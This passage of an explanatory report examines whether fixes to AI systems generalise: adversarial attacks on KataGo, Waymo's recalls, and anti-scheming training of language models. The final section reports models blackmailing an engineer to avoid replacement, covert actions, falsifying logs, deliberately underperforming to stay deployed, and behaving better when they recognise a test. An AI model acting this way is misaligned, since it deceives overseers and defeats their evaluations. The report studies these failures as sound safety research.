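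The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing the stones inside, but it doesn't take them, and it keeps predicting a win well after the ring is lost. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to win this way without a computer's help.

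In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that this happens because the network learns to judge a group by something like tracing it in every direction and adding up the liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties two, three or four times and judge the group to be much safer than it is. Wu estimates that this method causes no problems in more than 99.9% of natural games, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one. If he is right, the network has learned a shortcut like the cheese-seeking mouse's, although nobody arranged the training games to produce it.

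### Seeding the training games with rings

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written ring positions based on the adversary's strategy. Online players then found other ring positions that fooled the program. The developers added those too, eventually raising the share of these games to a few tenths of a percent.

The training worked against the old adversary. The project site *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the defended program, playing with search, never lost to that adversary. These games are a somewhat stronger test than a replay, because they unfold differently each time.

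The researchers then trained the old adversary further, this time against the defended program. This took 8% as much computing as the defence and raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, with only slight changes to its strategy.

How often such adversaries win depends on how much KataGo searches. The table gives results for three successive networks. Each was trained on more ring positions than the last and attacked by a newly fine-tuned adversary.

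| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The last two rows show KataGo failing, being repaired and failing again. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. Its training took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100), on top of the training it inherited from an earlier adversary, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's May 2024 network. The new adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

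The weakness behind the rising win rates in the table already existed in the older December network. The adversary with the larger ring beat that network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more often than the adversary built for it did. The first adversary hadn't learned to exploit the weakness, so the rising win rates don't mean that KataGo got worse.

### The gift strategy

The researchers also started one adversary from a much earlier stage of the original adversary's training, before it had learned to make rings. This adversary found a different fault and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

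The fault depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo offers it two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. The sacrifice is needless, and a human would not make it. Once the adversary captures the two stones, superko forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's that had looked dead survives.

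In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, Wu gives a more definite explanation of this failure than of the rings. He says the same shape appears fairly often in real games, where the moves came in a different order, so superko doesn't apply and the gift is harmless. When he changed the superko rule in positions where it decides who wins, the network's predictions didn't change. Two positions can therefore contain the same shape but need opposite moves only because they arose differently.

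Training against rings probably did not create this fault, since Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions. The fault takes only two or three moves to play out, so more search fixes it quickly. After Wu added examples to the training games, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. But nobody trained a new gift adversary against that network, and the old cyclic adversary's win rate had also dropped to zero before fine-tuning raised it again.

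### Nine rounds of alternating training

Hand-written positions cover whatever their authors think of. Tseng and colleagues tried to cover more by automating both sides. Starting from the undefended 2022 network, they repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops rising.
2. Train the adversary further against the new KataGo until it wins again or the computing budget for the round runs out.

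Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had just trained against, usually within a few GPU-days, and kept its defence against all the earlier ones. With a moderate amount of search, the last version lost only a low single-digit percentage of its games to adversaries it had trained against, so the weakness was nearly fixed as measured by a regression test of every attack so far.

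The adversary from the ninth round, which this last version had never practised against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained two adversaries that had no access to the intermediate versions. One, which leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other, which passes for its first few moves, won 91% at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. All three adversaries made rings too.

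The middle rounds show that a program can withstand one adversary and still be vulnerable to another. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their own targets whenever KataGo used even 16 visits of search. A developer who had stopped there might have concluded that the program was safe, but the ninth adversary beat every version from every round, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked.

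Retraining mostly left old weaknesses in place while fixing others. The newest adversary's strategy also beats older versions of the program, including ones trained before that strategy existed. If retraining had mainly moved the weaknesses to new situations, as it seems to have done for the Mario agent that began to fail other tests after its first repair, the strategy should do well only against the newest program.

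### A different kind of network

All the Go programs known to lose to the cyclic strategy used convolutional networks. These networks have small filters, so information takes many layers to cross the board, and a large ring might be hard for them to recognise as a ring. KataGo has extra components that gather information from the whole board, but it is still mostly convolutional.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch around a vision transformer, a network that can relate any part of the board to any other within a single layer. They estimated that it was about as strong as the best humans at 32,768 visits and stronger at 65,536. A public version, set up to answer faster but play slightly weaker, won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits. Even this low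 rate suggests that the weakness remained, because the adversary can't beat a competent amateur by ordinary play. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

A convolutional program trained in the same way was also highly vulnerable to the adversary built for the transformer. The weakness therefore isn't specific to one architecture, and the researchers suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays itself rarely encounters a large ring, because neither side has learned to make one. The hard mazes that Ruderman and colleagues found also defeated agents with different architectures, and the training distribution was again the most obvious explanation.

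A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers may help more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a network cut the success rate of the cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But that figure comes from 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The first defended KataGo also did very well against the old adversary's games, so the result doesn't establish how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

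### Variations that look alike to people

The adversaries from the nine rounds all used the same basic plan and differed mostly in the stones inside the ring. The first adversary made a small living group there, and the second made a very large one. In rounds four to six, the adversary first claimed its own territory, then let KataGo cut a small group off from the edge. The seventh and eighth used kos, places where the players can take single stones back and forth, subject to the rule against repetition. The ninth used a compact diamond.

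These variations matter little to a person who understands the plan. The answer is to capture the inner stones before the ring falls, and Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could do so virtually every time. All these scenarios are therefore solvable, and a player who could beat one variant could almost certainly beat the rest. But the researchers write that what the networks had learned did "not appear to generalize smoothly between these variations."

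The most important finding for anyone repairing an agent is that practice on varied failures gave the program a good defence against each kind of ring it had practised, but an unreliable one against the next kind. KataGo's developers started practice games from many ring positions. The alternating scheme supplied nine different opponents, and games from all the rounds were still in the training data at the end. Song and Schneider's obstacle-course results had seemed to support this kind of varied practice.

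Wu gives a plausible reason in the same discussion under *Beyond the Board*. Ring fights differ in many ways, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how big that eye is, whether the inner group is alive, how many liberties every group has, and whether there are kos. Ten features with only two values each would already give 1,024 kinds of position, and liberties can take many more values than two. Capturing races in ordinary Go vary about as much, but self-play covers them well enough for the network to learn them. Rings are too rare in self-play for that, and the network's knowledge of ordinary races doesn't seem to transfer to them. Each adversary finds one or two of the remaining gaps, more or less arbitrarily, and its training doesn't reward finding others once it is winning.

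On an 11-by-11 board, the researchers built a ring position that Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, the program correctly gave White 1.7%. It misjudges the first position because the stones connect all the way round, not because crowded boards or capturing races confuse it in general.

The Go evidence is harder to compare with the rest because whether a change is "slight" is a human judgement here. Nobody has defined a distance between ring positions, so there is no radius and no neighbourhood failure rate in the strict sense. Two of these variants might differ by many stones, and they are close only in the sense that a player can handle both with the same idea.

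### Worst-case variations and random ones

For a set of variations x′ of a known failure, random testing estimates the average of the failure probability F(x′), while an adversary looks for its maximum. The two can differ enormously, so the win rate of an adversary trained for hundreds of GPU-days to find a weakness doesn't measure the share of nearby scenarios that fail.

In an invented example, 1,000 equally common ring positions all fool a program, and retraining fixes 990 of them. A tester who draws from these positions at random now sees a failure rate of 1%, down from 100%. But an adversary that can always steer the game into one of the other ten still wins every time. If it can do so in only half its games, it wins half.

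KataGo may well be in roughly this state. Wu told Go Magic in March 2026 that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He gave no percentage, and the published experiments measure win rates for adversaries, not failure rates for randomly drawn rings. The 56% and 42% results show that damaging variations remain and that someone with enough computing power can find them, but not that a typical variation still fails. They give the developer of a parking agent no reason to expect half of nearby scenarios to fail.

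Some of the evidence depends less on optimisation, though. The ninth-round adversary had trained only against the researchers' own line of KataGo versions, yet it won 66% of games against the official December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the game with the large ring and reproduced the attack by hand against the same network at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt. Another variant was much harder and took more than twenty attempts at 512 visits.

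The worst case is the right measure for Go, where an opponent can repeat a winning strategy in every game. When nobody is looking for variations that make the agent fail, the average across variations matters more, with each failure weighted by the harm it does. An adversary's results show only the minimum for how bad the worst case is, so an adversary's failure proves little, as the weak adversaries of rounds five, six and eight showed.

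### How much the defences helped

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched a lot. Without a defence, the program lost 72% of games even at ten million visits. With seeded positions or alternating training, it lost a smaller share at 65,536 visits. Extra search helps because it eventually reaches the capture, whatever the network's initial evaluation was. In the 11-by-11 position, raising the search from 512 to 2,048 visits lowered White's estimated chance of winning from 79.9% to 6.5%.

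But using search to make up for poor judgement takes a lot of computation. To beat the strongest adversaries, the defended programs needed more search than they did to beat an ordinary copy of themselves playing at 512 visits. Cyclic attacks are particularly hard to counter with search because the deciding mistake can come many moves before the capture.

The computing needed for an attack rose less clearly. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 10% of the computing used to train the network it beat. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671, including the training it inherited, or about 9%. The ninth-round adversary took 7,337, or 26%. Seeding therefore increased the computing needed for an attack only in absolute terms, while alternating training also increased it relative to the computing used to train the target. Even after alternating training, one of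 the adversaries trained without the intermediate versions was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original had learned to beat the undefended program. The extra protection appeared only at higher levels of search, where that adversary's progress stalled.

Alternating training also made the program slightly weaker in ordinary play. The final version was weaker than the network it started from by about 107 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale for Go and chess. The older network beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. Both were still far stronger than any human.

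Encouragingly, training KataGo to resist known adversaries took 282 GPU-days across the nine rounds, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become fully robust if developers could generate enough different attacks with little compute, or if the program could learn more from each attack. Wu doubts that adding more attacks will be enough. He told Go Magic that the problem is "still unsolved" as a fundamental research problem, because however many examples developers add, some large ring with the wrong combination of features will still fool the network. He notes that people tend to grasp the idea after a few examples.

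According to KataGo's update log, the first official release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August because they are stronger and more efficient. The log includes no tests of the new networks on ring positions. They are much stronger than the transformer Tseng and colleagues trained, but that transformer's vulnerability to rings appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as it improved.

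## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Researchers could measure how well the repairs to KataGo worked by playing hundreds of games against each new version, but nobody outside Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, can test its cars that way. In November 2025 Waymo updated its cars' software to keep them from passing stopped school buses, but some cars continued to do so. The public evidence on this update comes from bus cameras, traffic citations and filings with regulators. These sources describe particular incidents, sometimes in detail, but do not show how often the cars handle a stopped bus correctly.

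When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and, on the driver's side, swings out a stop arm with a stop sign on it. Some buses also extend a crossing control arm at the front. Texas law, for example, requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped while the bus displays these signals.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, records in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the car stopped at first. It then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an inquiry,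 PE25013, on 17 October. It had only this one report, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and had kept a safe distance from the children. The company also told Insurance Journal (2025) that it had already made improvements for school buses and would make more in its next software release.

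In December Waymo gave a different explanation for the wider problem, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. A car stopping for a school bus could then classify itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo says the features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

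The first case Waymo knows of also dates from 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had folded back. The filing doesn't give the location. This may not be the Atlanta incident, because Waymo found it through its own monitoring and the car slowed rather than stopped.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The fix passed Waymo's validation, which the filing doesn't describe, and reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. The release also made other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not specify.

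The Austin school district's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), lists 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

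Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had paused service at those hours, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the software fix in November.

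### Incidents after the fix

The five Austin incidents after 5 November are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may still have been running the old software. Old software is a less likely explanation for an incident on 1 December, since Waymo says it had updated every affected car by 17 November. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it, according to a district statement quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

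Waymo also collected data with Austin's school buses, but there were further incidents in January. The best documented happened on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs it from video. The bus had stopped to pick up students, and the Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

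Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its inquiry with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing as saying "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The filing withholds the total as confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not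 a finding that the fix failed.

### What varied between the incidents

The two incidents with the fullest official descriptions happened on either side of the fix.

| | Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Austin, 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Before the fix | After the fix |
| Bus signals | Red lights, stop arm, crossing control arm | Red lights, two stop arms |
| Students | Getting off | Getting on |
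| Car's approach | From a side street, towards the bus's right side | From the opposite direction |
| Road | Junction with a side street | Undivided, five lanes, 35 mph limit |
| Light and weather | Not given | Daylight, clear and dry |
| Car's first response | Stopped | Stopped |
| Next step | Drove around the front of the bus | Asked remote staff, then drove past |

The signals were active in both cases, and both cars stopped before going on. The 5-mph case in Waymo's filing is similar, as is an Austin incident in which, according to Claims Journal, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. The cars responded to something in each scene, so they are unlikely to have missed the bus completely and seem to have had more trouble staying stopped than stopping.

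The records contain less detail about the other conditions. The bus in the 12 January incident was a 2025 Thomas Built and the one on the special-needs route was a 2023 International, but the NTSB doesn't suggest that the type of bus made a difference. It reports the lighting only for 12 January. The morning hours in the Austin district's demand begin before sunrise, so darkness could have contributed to other incidents, but these accounts don't establish that it did.

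These incidents are only loosely variations of one another. Langosco and colleagues changed only where the maze generator placed the cheese, whereas nearly everything differed between Atlanta and Austin. Comparing the incidents in the two cities can't show which difference mattered, or whether the updated car would have remained stopped in the Atlanta scene.

### Why the cars may have kept passing buses

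As Waymo describes it, the fix changed a general priority, which should apply at any stopped school bus whose signals the car has recognised. That looks less narrow than the repair in the invented braking example. But the fix may still have been narrow if it removed one reason for driving past a bus and left others.

The 12 January incident supports this second reading. If the software treated the agent's "No" as meaning that the bus had no active signals, a rule about buses with active signals would not have stopped the car. The remote agent made the immediate error, but the car had needed remote help with a bus that had flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight, and it then acted on an answer that contradicted those signals. Better training for remote staff might have prevented this incident without making the software any better at recognising the signals.

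It is unclear how many of the other incidents involved remote staff. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance in every incident, provide video of any remote help, and explain the car's decisions. The answers would greatly help to distinguish staff errors from software faults, but they are not public.

More than one fault may also have existed before the fix. Waymo first said the Atlanta incident involved signals the car couldn't see, whereas the recall concerns a car that yields to a bus and then determines that it is in the way. Both could be true of the same incident, but changing the car's priorities would not help it see a hidden stop sign. Education Week reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any before 20 August can't be due to the release that Waymo blames.

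The numbers in the NHTSA recall report are also consistent with other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven of the Austin violations are not among the 12. Some of these may never have led to a citation, or may have come too late to be listed, so the gap doesn't prove that there was a second fault.

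More driving and closer reporting could explain much of the rise in incidents. NHTSA put the fleet at about 2,000 cars in October 2025, and by November 2026 it was 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Austin had recently fitted cameras to its buses' stop arms, and The Verge Today notes that similar incidents elsewhere could be going unnoticed. After October 2025, Waymo also had to give NHTSA details of every incident it knew about, whether or not the police had issued a citation.

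Extra miles and better cameras can't explain why an updated car passes a stopped bus. If the fix had removed every cause, more driving would have produced no new incidents. Most plausibly, the fix corrected a real fault but left at least one other cause, while a growing fleet and closer scrutiny added to the incident count. The evidence for a second cause is good for the 12 January incident and weak for the others.

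The internals of Waymo's software are not public, and the recall report doesn't specify whether engineers retrained a neural network, rewrote a rule or did both. Either change could leave failures that would look the same to someone watching from the street. A retrained network could have learned to stay stopped only in scenes like those in its training data, as Zhang and colleagues' maze agents did with their layouts, or a rewritten rule could fail because the network feeding it gave it wrong information about the bus.

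### What field reports can show about a repair

A single incident with updated software shows that the cars can still pass a stopped school bus, but it doesn't show that the original fault has returned. Calculating the rate of such incidents also requires the number of times the cars encountered stopped school buses.

NHTSA's statement that the "majority" of incidents came after the fix doesn't show whether they became more or less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the recall query opened almost 51 weeks after that. If there had been 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second, the weekly number would have fallen by over 70%. With 10 before and 90 after, it would have risen by about 60%. Both cases fit NHTSA's statement, and neither accounts for school holidays or the growth of the fleet.

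Violations in Austin may have become less frequent after the fix. The school district counted an average of 1.5 a week up to 20 November, then four more in the nine weeks to 23 January. If holidays took up three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced about nine violations in the remaining six. At that rate, four or fewer would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. Better detection doesn't explain the drop, because the cameras were already recording violations before the fix, but Waymo may also have changed its routes or remote procedures in those weeks.

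Waymo's main evidence is its statement to reporters in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not check this statement. If true, it is encouraging, and it covers a much longer period than the Austin comparison. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a stopped bus without anybody issuing a citation, as in the first case in Waymo's recall filing.

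How much the absence of citations proves depends on two unknown numbers. Let N be the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus, and c the share of illegal passes that lead to a citation. As with an unbroken run of passes in random testing, seeing no citations rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about

3/(N · c).

If there were 30,000 encounters and every illegal pass led to a citation, that limit would be 1 in 10,000. If only one pass in ten led to a citation, it would be 1 in 1,000. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. Waymo's answer would give N, the total number of encounters. An audit of bus-camera footage could be used to estimate c, the fraction of illegal passes that lead to a citation.

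Even an accurate estimate of the overall rate might not reveal that a car fails whenever it arrives from a side street. To test the repair directly, Waymo could park a bus on a closed course and run the old and new software through the same set of variations, changing the angle of approach, the lighting and the signals one at a time. The test could also include wrong answers from remote staff. Waymo already uses closed-course trials when it expands its service, and it may have done something similar to validate the fix. Without the list of scenarios and the results, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had tested the kinds of incidents that occurred later.

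### Waymo's safety record and Koopman's criticism

Waymo argues more broadly that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). It now says they have 95% fewer serious crashes. The recall report adds that the school-bus fault caused no collisions, and that the systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses.

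A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus but reliably brakes for children is less dangerous than one that also fails to brake reliably for them. But a fleet's injury record averages over all its driving, and encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of that. Until a car hit a child, the overall record could stay excellent even if the fleet passed every stopped school bus it met.

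Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in automated vehicle safety, accuses Waymo of choosing to "gamble with children's lives". In remarks quoted by The Verge Today, he says that Waymo may like the odds but that the gamble isn't the company's to make. His objection is about who may impose a known risk on children while a company works on a repair, so a low injury rate doesn't answer it.

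Waymo could reply that taking its cars off the road would put more people in cars driven by humans, and humans also pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the 12 January incident, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses before it decided on the recall. If humans do it more often than Waymo's cars, a pause during school hours might not have made children safer. The recall report gives neither rate, so nobody outside the company can check the comparison. Waymo has been more willing to pause on freeways, where it has repeatedly restricted driving while it worked on a fix.

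### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures also continued after a recall, and the filings contain more detail about what the fix was supposed to cover. The problem first appeared in Phoenix in April 2026, when six cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

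NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for these failures. The cars either didn't recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The remedy addressed both and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

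Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction, according to the new recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November because of two incidents, which Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the Highway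 101 entries to 5 November, so either these were not the three cars in the recall filing or one of the dates is wrong.

The June remedy clearly covered the Highway 101 situation. Its stated purpose was to improve how the cars recognise and prioritise freeway construction zones, and the Bay Area cars had done almost exactly the same thing in May, driving past cones into a closed lane. The June recall named only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. But Waymo said in July that all its driverless cars had received the remedy software, so a gap in the rollout is unlikely to explain what happened on Highway 101.

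The June update improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Published accounts of the Highway 280 incident describe a rolling police roadblock and don't mention construction there, so the update probably didn't apply. Only the first incident is good evidence that the recall's fix was incomplete, although a developer could count both as freeway failures after a recall.

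The freeway case is therefore stronger evidence of an incomplete repair than the school-bus case, where the one well-documented failure after the fix involved a wrong answer from a person. The freeway failure rate is still unknown, because the number of closed lanes that the cars avoided correctly is not public.

Waymo stopped freeway trips in all its markets after California's decision and filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The hand-signal fault resembles the school-bus problem, although nothing published links their causes. Waymo had corrected that fault before it filed, but as of 30 November, Rivers reports, the only remedy for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways. This protects road workers while it lasts, but it doesn't make the cars any less likely to drive into a closed freeway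 lane if they encounter one.

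## Language-model agents trained against a known misbehaviour

A language-model agent reads what it is given and writes commands to open a file, send an email or run some code. Because most of a failing scenario is text, the agent's developers can rewrite it thousands of times, whereas outsiders can't rerun Waymo's school-bus incidents with one detail changed. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained models against known misbehaviour and then tested them on scenarios unlike those used in training.

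### Scenarios made of text

A scenario for such an agent consists of its instructions, the tools it may use, the documents and messages it can read, and a goal. In one scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, an agent that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced. Some models blackmailed an engineer to prevent this. Anthropic deliberately closed off every ethical way for the agent to reach its goal, but an agent can still pass by giving up the goal and accepting its replacement.

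A variation might reword the messages, offer different tools, or move the same temptation from a company's inbox to a research laboratory. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as Claude. There is no agreed way to measure how far apart two such scenarios are, so "near" and "distant" are human judgements here, as they were for the rings in Go.

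These models choose their words partly at random, so the rates below are averages over many runs.

### Training against covert actions

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* is a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. "Scheming" means pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

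Researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short list of principles and reason about them before acting. The list forbids covert actions and strategic deception. It also requires the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply, and to make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations.

The held-out tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them independently of the training environments, with other methods and for other purposes. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests differed too much from the training scenarios for memorised responses to explain such a large drop.

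Rare but serious failures remained, and the improvement was smaller in realistic conversations. In a separate test, OpenAI measured deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, in conversations representative of ChatGPT's real use. The deception rate fell by slightly more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests use different methods, so the reductions aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI does not fully understand why this one was smaller.

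### Models that recognise a test

One possible reason is that the models had learned to recognise tests. They would then be using signs of a test as a shortcut, much as the maze mouse used the upper right corner. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has merely overfitted to features of its tests from one that deliberately behaves well when it thinks it is being tested. Both would pass the test but might misbehave in real use, and no one could tell them apart from the test results alone.

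OpenAI and Apollo edited the models' written reasoning to test whether awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and less common when they inserted such remarks. The models also recognised tests more often after the anti-scheming training, although ordinary capabilities training had the same effect. Some of the thirtyfold reduction in covert actions may therefore be due to the models recognising that they were being tested.

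Test recognition alone could explain the fall in o3's rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% only if o3 recognised the test in at least about 97% of the runs that would otherwise have gone wrong (1 − 0.4/13 ≈ 0.97). This assumes that the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and that o3 never acted covertly once it did. Models mention tests much less often than that. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that o3 mentioned that it might be in a test in 20.6% of alignment-test samples by late in its capability training, up from 2%. But a model can recognise a test without writing it down, so recognition could still explain the whole fall, although this is unlikely.

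Schoen and Nitishinskaya also followed the ordinary version of o3 from that point to its release. In one scenario, the rate at which it falsified logs fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The share of samples in which it reasoned about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, either because it had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or because it had stopped writing such thoughts down. Over the same period, a related misbehaviour, deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in another scenario, where a high score would keep the model from being deployed.

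Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts an Anthropic analysis of a model that almost never misbehaved in tests but often recognised them. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. The effect may well differ between models and between tests.

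A very low failure rate can be hard to interpret if the agent recognises that it is being tested. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs in September 2026, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days to test it. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

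Counting such remarks misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore also measures how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked.

### Ten misbehaviours and tests kept out of training

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied a wider range of faults in small open models with two to seven billion parameters. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods, try each for about half an hour on a single processor, and improve on the best. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve scores on, but never saw the test questions.

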